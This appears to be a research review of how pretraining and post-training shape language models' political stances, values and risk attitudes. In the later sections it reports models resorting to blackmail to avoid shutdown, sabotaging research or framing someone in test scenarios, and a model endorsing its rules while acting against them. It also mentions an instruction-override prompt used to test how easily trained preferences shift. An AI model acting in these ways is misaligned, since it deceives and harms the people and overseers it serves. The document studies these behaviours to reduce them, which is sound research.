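Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much further training is needed to override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a setting so that ordinary pretraining could not have taught the model what to do. The model chooses crews for trading ships, and it can either follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, it saw 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew.

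In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit, this fell to 13%. The reverse experiment had a similar but smaller effect. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

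Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. The documents did not affect the 4B model's behaviour at any dose they tried, which suggests that a model may need to be a certain size to learn a motive this way. The type of later training also mattered. In a separate test with Gemma 4, they replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning and did not let the model reason first. The charter documents then made a difference of only 8 percentage points, and the model mostly chose profit.

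In this setting, the documents determined the model's behaviour mainly when the later examples did not settle which behaviour to choose. This may understate pretraining's influence, because the examples came last and used the same task as the test. Ordinary post-training seldom targets one behaviour so closely.

Political questions probably lie somewhere in between. The preference pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined rarely differed in stance, so training on them would mostly preserve an existing lean. But about 2.6% of Olmo 3's instruction data is political, with six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the shipping experiment, an even smaller share of one-sided examples reversed the model's choices, so a small share of political data in post-training doesn't imply a small effect.

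## What do instruction tuning and preference training change?

Developers rarely put together instruction or preference data to change a model's stance, so the shipping experiment doesn't show what ordinary post-training does. Researchers have studied this by comparing base models with the chat models made from them, and by tracking models during training on data in which the researchers control the opinions expressed.

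### Early comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans who had answered the same 1,498 survey questions. They read each model's answers from its token probabilities and scored the match with each group of people from 0 (as far apart as the options allow) to 1 (identical). Two of the base models and two models trained on human feedback scored as follows:

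| Group | j1-grande, base | j1-grande-v2-beta, feedback | davinci, base | text-davinci-003, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models are about equally close to liberals and conservatives, or a little closer to conservatives. Both feedback-trained models are closer to liberals than to conservatives. But text-davinci-003 is also further from liberals than davinci is, which seems odd for a model that has moved left.

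A model can move toward liberal answers and still score lower with liberals, because the score measures how closely the model's distribution of answers matches the group's. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that says yes half the time scores 0.9 with both groups. If it starts saying yes every time, it takes the liberal side, but its scores fall to 0.6 with liberals and 0.4 with conservatives. Something similar probably happened to text-davinci-003, which gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers shifted toward the liberal side and also became much more concentrated on a single option. The change varied by topic, and even the generally liberal OpenAI models gave conservative answers on religion.

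Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, well into the libertarian left, but most of them scored in the centre on the Nolan Test. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families were roughly neutral on average.

However, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to sort responses into the tests' answer options, and its labels agreed with Rozado's own only 56% of the time for the base models, compared with 93% for the chat models. A neutral average from such data is almost uninformative, and Rozado calls it inconclusive. In a summary of the study, Rozado adds that pretraining might produce a left lean that becomes visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.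 Later studies of matched pairs haven't fully ruled this out.

### More extreme answers, and more neutral ones

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) separates decisiveness from direction more clearly. It reports the probability that models give to "yes" on political questions:

| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 |
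| Llama 8B, chat | 44.4% | 38.0 |
| Llama 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 |
| Llama 70B, chat | 50.4% | 41.0 |
| Llama 405B, chat | 51.6% | 46.4 |

The 70B base model gave "yes" a probability close to 55% on nearly every question. Its chat version had almost the same average, but its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. Comparing the averages would therefore miss nearly everything that post-training changed in this pair. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, though. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and the chat version still answered "no" to 1,156 of them.

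Instruction tuning also makes models more likely to give neutral answers when the format allows them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and allowed the models to support, oppose, stay neutral or say they weren't sure. With instruction tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen.

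These results are compatible because a chat model can learn both to avoid taking sides when it has the choice and to give a definite answer when the question requires one. Post-training would therefore appear to make models more opinionated in a study that used only the yes-or-no format, and less opinionated in one that used only the posts.

### Taking sides between countries

In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made the strongest claim for post-training. They tested seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair from a different developer. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers took the country names from 28 pairs of countries and asked the questions in English, French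 and Chinese.

To remove several artefacts, the researchers included versions of each type of dispute with the roles swapped and averaged over both orders of the countries. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name the other country here, whereas a model that is only biased towards the word "China" would name China in answer to both questions. The main analysis kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed.

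The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of favouring a country, so 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1. For the four Chinese developers, the scores for China in English were:

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
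| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Bladon and Bent describe the change in Qwen as an 18-fold shift in odds. That figure matches the chat model's distance from even odds (e^2.91, about 18.4). The change from the base model is 3.06 in log-odds, or about a 21-fold shift. This discrepancy hardly matters to the argument, because the base model was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

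The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, moved against China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven developers' models, all except Yi, as shifting in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 3.2%.

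The pattern across developers is weaker than "six of seven" suggests. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters in English, so its score reflects a tiny fraction of its likely output. GLM's base model behaved unlike all the others, possibly because it had already been trained on some instructions. Without those two families, the count is four of five. For the Western models, the count measures a move away from China, which isn't the same as favouring the developer's own country. Mistral is French, but its chat model scored −1.46 on France when questioned in English and was favourable (+0.45) only when questioned in French.

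Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The preference held across three rewordings of the question, and an instruction to be as neutral as possible reduced the score from 3.09 to 1.37 but did not eliminate it. It also extended to invented countries, among which Qwen rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. But when Qwen first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two, its score fell to 0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Qwen's probabilities shift reliably with the country's name, but a user who asks for a reasoned answer might not notice the preference.

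Post-training can move model families in opposite directions on the same question. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on situations in which a local custom conflicts with what a person wants. In one, a guest in India can wait for the host before eating or start while the food is hot. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to accept the personal preference, and Qwen slightly more likely. It made DeepSeek, and especially Mistral, more likely to require the custom. Mistral's chat version usually required it even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it.

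Developers want assistants to be both respectful and helpful. Borah and colleagues suggest that when these goals conflict, some kinds of post-training favour respect and others favour helpfulness. The comparison can't test that explanation, but it is evidence against any general rule that instruction tuning makes models more individualistic or more conformist.

### When stances change during training

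A matched pair shows only the start and end of post-training, and commercial developers rarely reveal what happened in between. Bhatia and colleagues ran the stages themselves on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved many intermediate versions. They measured two things for each stance on each topic:

- Drift magnitude is the share of answers taking that stance at the end of a training stage minus the share at the start.
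- Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share first comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the drift magnitude for neutral answers on immigration was 38 points, the rise described earlier. The drift time was 0.09, meaning the change was essentially complete after 9% of the instruction tuning. Models shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral replies, wrote the answers. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and models trained on it became more supportive.

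The researchers then continued with preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two popular datasets whose paired answers seldom differ in stance. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and pushes only until the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They conclude that this stage changes values little or not at all, but their figures for UltraFeedback support a more qualified conclusion. The table gives the change in supportive answers, with the change in neutral answers in brackets, in percentage points:

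| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 (−5) | +7 (−13) | +11 (−10) |
| Immigration | +11 (−10) | +2 (−12) | +18 (−17) |
| Climate change | +20 (−18) | +1 (−10) | +27 (−24) |

The 27-point rise is larger than the 15-point shift Alpaca caused on immigration during instruction tuning. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine cases. So ordinary preference data rarely reversed a stance, but it did make models take sides more often on these topics.

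To test the algorithms on data that consistently favoured one stance, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always marked it as rejected. PPO barely changed Llama 3 3B's stance on immigration with either version. DPO raised support by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred, though support was already common after instruction tuning. When opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points.

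The formula from the first section roughly predicts DPO's uneven result, since an answer that starts out rare stays in the minority when the same multiplier is applied. The strength of PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model probably explains why it didn't change stances. The finding that preference training doesn't change stances therefore depends partly on the popular datasets and common training settings.

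Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports something similar for much larger models. The team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the instruction-tuning stage, then compared them with the finished models. The instruction-tuned and finished models refused requests, cheated on a programming task and made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas at very similar rates. The tests didn't cover political stances, and the team credits pretraining and instruction tuning together, without separating their effects.

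### From an uneven mix of opinions to a stronger preference

Real instruction data contain a mix of opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers match the proportions in its training data, so that a 70:30 mix produces a model that answers 70:30. They took survey questions on which two groups usually disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, and wrote 25 variants of each question used in training. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did the same for groups that differ in education and in religion.

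Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) each went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mix, so only the final stage introduced the imbalance.

The agreement score counts how often the model's answers match each group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

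The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than the training mix is, in the same direction. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.9, amplification is 0.2. If agreement is 0.6, amplification is −0.1, so the model still leans Democratic, but less than its training data.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions whose content had appeared in training. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared full probability distributions, so the models had learned a distribution more lopsided than the data. The amplification was therefore not just a result of always taking a model's most probable answer, which would make even a model that had learned a 70:30 split perfectly give the majority answer every time. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction but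 by less, and the shift levelled off once the training mix was more uneven than about 70:30.

SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO amplified most. The paths ending in GRPO amplified least, especially when DPO came just before it. If DPO has already made the model so confident that every answer in a GRPO group is the same, every reward equals the group's average and GRPO gets no training signal. Low amplification in that case may only show that GRPO changed the model little, not that it reproduces a mix of opinions more faithfully.

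Reasoning made a bigger practical difference. When the models reasoned before answering, they still learned the preference but didn't exaggerate it, and their agreement scores stayed close to the training mix.

### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo their earlier training. They took 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on every mix.

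A second round of SFT with a roughly balanced mix brought all 11 versions back to about 0.5. DPO with a balanced mix left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mix brought certain versions back to 0.5.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) have different effects because they optimise different things. SFT trains a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its data, so balanced data produce balanced answers whatever the model's starting preference. DPO multiplies the model's starting odds of giving one answer over another, and with balanced data the multiplier is about one, so the starting preference remains. A developer who adds a balanced set of political comparisons at the DPO stage may therefore leave an existing lean almost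 unchanged. SFT controls the lean more reliably, but it also exaggerates any imbalance left in its data.

The order of training affected how easily a prompt could change the models' answers, a difference the final score doesn't measure. When a prompt told Democratic-leaning models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer, those that had leaned Democratic since the first of two training stages switched on 14% of the relevant questions, compared with 39% for those that had been neutral after the first stage.

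### Preferences passed on by a teacher model

Developers often have a stronger model write the answers in their instruction data. Liu and colleagues found that these answers can carry a preference even when they have nothing to do with politics. They took pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite preferences and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, on common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on those answers.

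In every combination, the student of the more Democratic teacher ended up more Democratic than the student of the more Republican one, and students picked up their teachers' education and religion preferences in the same way. The gap was largest when the teacher had gone through SFT and GRPO, and smallest when it had gone through SFT and DPO, although the teachers' own preferences were about equally strong. The preferences also passed through the mathematics answers, which the teachers wrote out in full. This suggests that the students had learned more than a habit of choosing certain option numbers, which could have affected their answers to the opinion questions because those also used numbered options.

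Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes a related effect in Gemini. The traits it studies include doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's instruction data. The model showed both traits after training on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and showed them less after training on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

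The team then looked for the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Replacing and deleting role-play prompts, about 5% of the total, had the same contrasting effects on blackmail. The model still seems to learn the behaviour from the remaining Gemini answers unless some examples clearly show a different one. Deleting biased political answers from a training set could fail for the same reason, though none of these studies tried it.

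If many developers train on answers from a few popular models, this could help explain why chatbots from competing companies lean in similar directions. A chatbot could acquire a political lean this way even if its developer included no political examples in the training data. How much of the similarity arises this way is unknown, because most developers don't disclose which models wrote their data.

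### From English to other languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tests whether training in one language changes a model's answers in others. The paper first tests 15 instruction-tuned models on European voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The six models with sufficiently stable answers showed few differences between languages, even though public opinion in the corresponding countries differs considerably.

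That could be a coincidence, so the researchers used DPO to shift the political leanings of two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version of each to prefer left-wing responses and another to prefer right-wing ones, using statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' answers shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference that remained between languages was on the welfare state, in the version of Llama trained towards the right.

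The shift was less complete when the models wrote freely. When asked for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, nearly all versions still leaned left. The versions trained towards the right, which had agreed with right-wing statements on a questionnaire, also leaned left, but less strongly.

Weeber and colleagues tested only widely used Western languages and one kind of opinion. In Bladon and Bent's study, language sometimes mattered more. Qwen's score for China was +2.91 in English and +1.92 in Chinese. Five of the seven chat models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the difference wasn't reliably larger than in their base models. So an English-speaking team can easily change a model's political answers for German users without intending to, but testing a model in English doesn't reliably show how it will rate China when the user writes in Chinese.

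### How this fits with the evidence for pretraining

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, while Lerner and Yvon conclude that political fairness comes from pretraining. These results hardly conflict, because Lerner and Yvon measured how well models predict politicians' words rather than how models answer questions.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the direction of leanings versus their size. Suppose a base model's leanings on three issues are −0.02, +0.01 and +0.03, and the chat model's are −0.40, +0.20 and +0.60. Judged only by correlation, which is perfect here, pretraining would seem to decide everything. But the chat model's leanings are twenty times as large, and a test too coarse to detect the base model's would suggest that post-training created them. Similarly, in the cross-tuning experiment, the direction of belief bias depended on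 the base model but showed only after instruction tuning.

Bladon and Bent's figures partly fit this pattern. All seven base models scored below zero on China, and the three Western models and Yi scored further below zero after post-training. In those four, post-training may simply have strengthened an existing leaning, so the developer's nationality isn't needed to explain the change. This doesn't explain Qwen, whose base model was neutral or very slightly unfavourable to China and whose chat version was strongly favourable. Qwen is good evidence that post-training can also determine the direction of a leaning. However, Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have a leaning that forced-choice questions fail to bring out. Settling this for Qwen would require applying Alibaba's post-training to a different base model.

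The effect of post-training also depends on the disposition. Post-training data contain many examples of how an assistant should handle a contested question, so it is unsurprising that neutrality and political stance follow those data quickly. Few instruction sets contain examples relevant to whether "Love" is greater than "Freedom", or to judging an argument by its conclusion, and the base model's influence on these lasts longer. The Gemini traits differ in a similar way. Date confusion and blackmail depended mostly on the teacher that wrote the training answers. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying the model is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher but seemed to differ between the Gemini and Olmo base models.

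Chatbots most plausibly lean left because pretraining on left-leaning text gives them a starting lean, and instruction tuning then makes their answers more definite and adds a left lean of its own. About 86% of the documents in Olmo 3's instruction data that lean either way lean left. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on a mix that uneven produced a strong preference even after they diluted it with ordinary tasks. But their examples were direct answers to survey questions, so the less direct material in Olmo 3's data probably has a smaller effect.

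## Does post-training replace a leaning or hide it?

A chat model that sets out both sides of every argument may have lost its base model's one-sided leanings, or it may still have them and rarely show them. Ordinary questions can't distinguish the two cases because the answers look the same. But a leaning that was only hidden could return in an unfamiliar task or after a little more training, which should not happen if it was replaced. Researchers have looked for hidden leanings inside models and tested how far trained values carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

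### Reading a model's internal state

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a text into a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, such as how Republican a text is. The weights define a direction, and the further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

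A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from only a few of the "features" in a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it seems to stand for.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The layer 18 probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

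The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because the first is for pairs of tweets and the second is for single tweets. The parties' average scores differ by 1.94 standard deviations. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the best cut-off would sort about 83% of tweets correctly. Tam attributes part of the remaining gap to tweets with no political content, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", but those should be just as hard for the probe to classify. A more likely reason is that the probe was trained on labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without seeing any examples.

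### Llama before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the layer-18 direction to compare the base and chat versions of the model on the 84 sentence openings mentioned earlier. Given an opening about Donald Trump's presidency, the base model called the presidency a disaster for the environment and credited the Biden administration with undoing the damage. The chat model gave the dates of the presidency and began a list of its key aspects. The two versions gave similar advice on the best way to cook a steak.

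| Scores on the 84 openings | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting what the model writes. The sparse autoencoder seemed to confirm this. Tam read the top tweets for each feature and identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features activated occasionally in the base model and never in the chat model. Tam then pushed both models' activations along some of the features while they wrote. The base model mocked or championed federal diversity programmes, depending on the feature, while the chat model kept describing them neutrally.

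### How much of the conclusion survives

Tam trained the probe only on the chat model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Post-training changes which features are active, so the same direction could mean something else in the base model. A partisan reading would require a second probe, trained on the base model.

Given this caveat, the fall in range from 1.753 to about 0.4 shows only that the base model's activations vary more along a direction whose meaning is known for the chat model. The range also depends heavily on one opening about the Heritage Foundation, which scored 1.253 and accounts for about 29% of the variance in the base model's scores.

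The scores are hard to interpret even for the chat model. Its average of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although its answers were neutral. Tam attributes 0.114 of the score to a constant that reflects where congressional tweets lie on average. That seems too high, because the average over all tweets has to fall between the Democratic average (−0.086) and the Republican average (0.080). Another 0.03 comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, so the score partly measures style.

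The prompt format may also have narrowed the range. The chat model started new sentences instead of finishing the openings, so it probably received them as messages from a user. Chat formats end every user message with the same marker, and if Tam read the activations there, that would partly explain why the scores were closer together. In Tam's earlier study, the same chat model did finish such openings, and it sometimes wrote one-sided text even after Tam had removed the partisan direction. The model's neutrality may therefore depend on whether it is addressed as an assistant.

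Two findings don't depend on the base model's scores. Post-training made the open-ended answers much more neutral, which is clear from reading them. The chat model's activations also still separate the parties, since Tam found the direction there. The experiment with individual features adds some evidence of continuity, because pushing along them changed the base model's writing in the expected political direction. Tam also points out that each push moved the score equally in both models, but this would happen in any model, because adding a fixed amount along a feature changes the score by a fixed amount.

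I don't think this amounts to a hidden leaning. A political scientist can tell which party wrote a tweet without agreeing with it, and a neutral assistant would need the same ability to describe both parties fairly. Post-training hid a range of partisan voices rather than a single leaning, since the base model defended abortion rights but attacked Medicare for All.

In the earlier study, amplifying the partisan direction inside the chat model often brought back one-sided text, sometimes with invented quotations from real politicians. But some of the text favored the opposite side from the one intended. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral, so the partisan content is probably spread over several directions.

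### A few hundred slanted answers

Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring out a partisan voice on subjects absent from the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to 200 economics questions. Models trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and models trained on left-leaning answers moved left. The shift even extended to everyday topics such as holiday plans. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

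The researchers also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning it, and its answers moved in the same direction but less far. GPT-4.1 therefore already associated right-leaning economics with right-leaning views on other subjects, presumably because the two often appear together in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning increased the effect of that association on its answers.

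The right-trained model also seems to have become less restrained in general, not just more right-wing. Its extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the equivalent left-wing prompts. Writing the same training answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone weakened the political shift, so the style of the data mattered as well as the opinions in it.

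### Teaching values that carry over

Developers would like good values to spread as easily. Anthropic had found that models, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

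| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The first kind of training, on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did the right thing in situations very like the test, helped only a little. Training on answers that also explained why an action was right worked much better. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the test the model acts by itself with software tools. Even so, the advice data matched the best result with 1/28 of the text.

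The training needed high-quality advice to work. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no added training.

Training on scenarios like the test also generalised poorly. It lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

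Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not aimed at blackmail. In another experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the values would survive training that pushes against them.

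Two smaller findings suggest that the older behaviour was still there. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Some of the trained values therefore seem to belong to a character that the model doesn't always play. This is better evidence of a surviving disposition than Tam's probe, because it concerns the model's behaviour and not only its activations.

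### Why the results look inconsistent

The most pessimistic assessment also comes from Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a post about research plans, so it can't be weighed against the percentages above, but it doesn't contradict them. Lindsey is describing how often developers get training to generalize broadly. Kutasov and colleagues showed that this is possible, but they tried many versions of their data, and the most obvious approach was among those that failed to generalize.

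The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues also found weak carry-over. Their models trained on documents about all seven rules of the charter, but the worked examples could be solved with only five. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53%, compared with 19% for a version that had not trained on the charter documents. Gemma 3 27B scored 37% with the documents and 26% without them. In a second test, with an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from the examples less often as fine-tuning went on.

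Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. As with Anthropic's advice data, these results cover only the methods that did best in a search. The agents could also check their progress against public benchmarks, which is harder to do for a loosely defined target such as character.

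Training on 200 answers about economics can shift a model's views on the environment, yet training on 10,000 examples of good conduct barely reduces sabotage. One possible explanation is that right-leaning economists are common in pretraining text, so a few examples are enough for the model to adopt their other views too. An AI that calmly accepts being shut down is much rarer in that text, so post-training may have to teach what such an AI is like in general as well as give examples of its conduct. The success of Anthropic's stories fits this explanation, but the studies used different models and measures, and none of them tested it.

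### Telling a replaced disposition from a suppressed one

Asking a model about its values isn't enough to tell how it will act. When Baines and colleagues added the 2% of examples that favoured profit, GLM-4.5-Air mostly stopped following the charter, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

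Misbehaviour in an unfamiliar situation is also ambiguous. It shows that the old disposition still operates there, but post-training may never have changed it in that kind of situation. It would be better evidence of suppression if the old behaviour returned in situations where post-training had clearly changed it.

For political leanings, researchers could train separate probes on the base and chat models to predict each model's own stance, rather than the party of a tweet's author. The chat model might still contain a signal that matches the side the base model took. If strengthening that signal restored the base model's answer, and equally large pushes in random directions did not, suppression would describe the change better than replacement.

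A simpler test would take two models that now answer alike, only one of which used to lean left, and give both the same small amount of left-leaning training. If the model that used to lean left shifts left faster, part of its old leaning had survived. If both shift at the same rate, there is little reason to call the leaning hidden. The test could use the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Liu and colleagues rebalanced with instruction tuning. Training all of them on the same slightly uneven mix of data would show whether the formerly partisan versions return to their old leanings sooner than the others develop one.

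## Does post-training make models more cautious about risk?

Researchers can calculate a gamble's average payoff, which gives them a neutral point that political questions lack. In one experiment, brief training on harmless, helpful and honest answers made a model extremely cautious with money. Ordinary post-training seems to have a much weaker effect, and recent chat models differ widely in how much risk they accept.

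### One gamble and an invested share

Suppose a coin toss pays $20 or nothing. Its expected value, the average payoff over many tosses, is $10. Someone who would rather have a certain $8 than toss the coin is risk-averse. A risk-neutral person finds the toss as good as a certain $10, and a risk-seeking person might choose the toss over a certain $12. A person's certainty equivalent is the certain amount they find just as good as the gamble.

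Researchers can also ask how much of a sum someone would bet. In one standard task the player has $10 and can stake any part of it. The player has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked therefore gains, on average,

0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × 1.00 ≈ 0.155 dollars

A risk-neutral player stakes all $10. If a player has only that $10 and values money by its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, the best stake is about $1.29. A smaller stake indicates more risk aversion, provided that the player understands the bet. A model that misinterprets the winnings as including the returned stake would calculate an average loss of 17.5 cents per dollar staked, and under that interpretation it would be right to stake nothing.

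### Training on 178 examples

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) first surveyed 30 models. They asked each one 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, although some rarely answered (GPT-4 declined 162 times). They also asked each model how much of $10 it would bet, with even odds of doubling or losing the stake. Average bets ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for a small model based on Baichuan.

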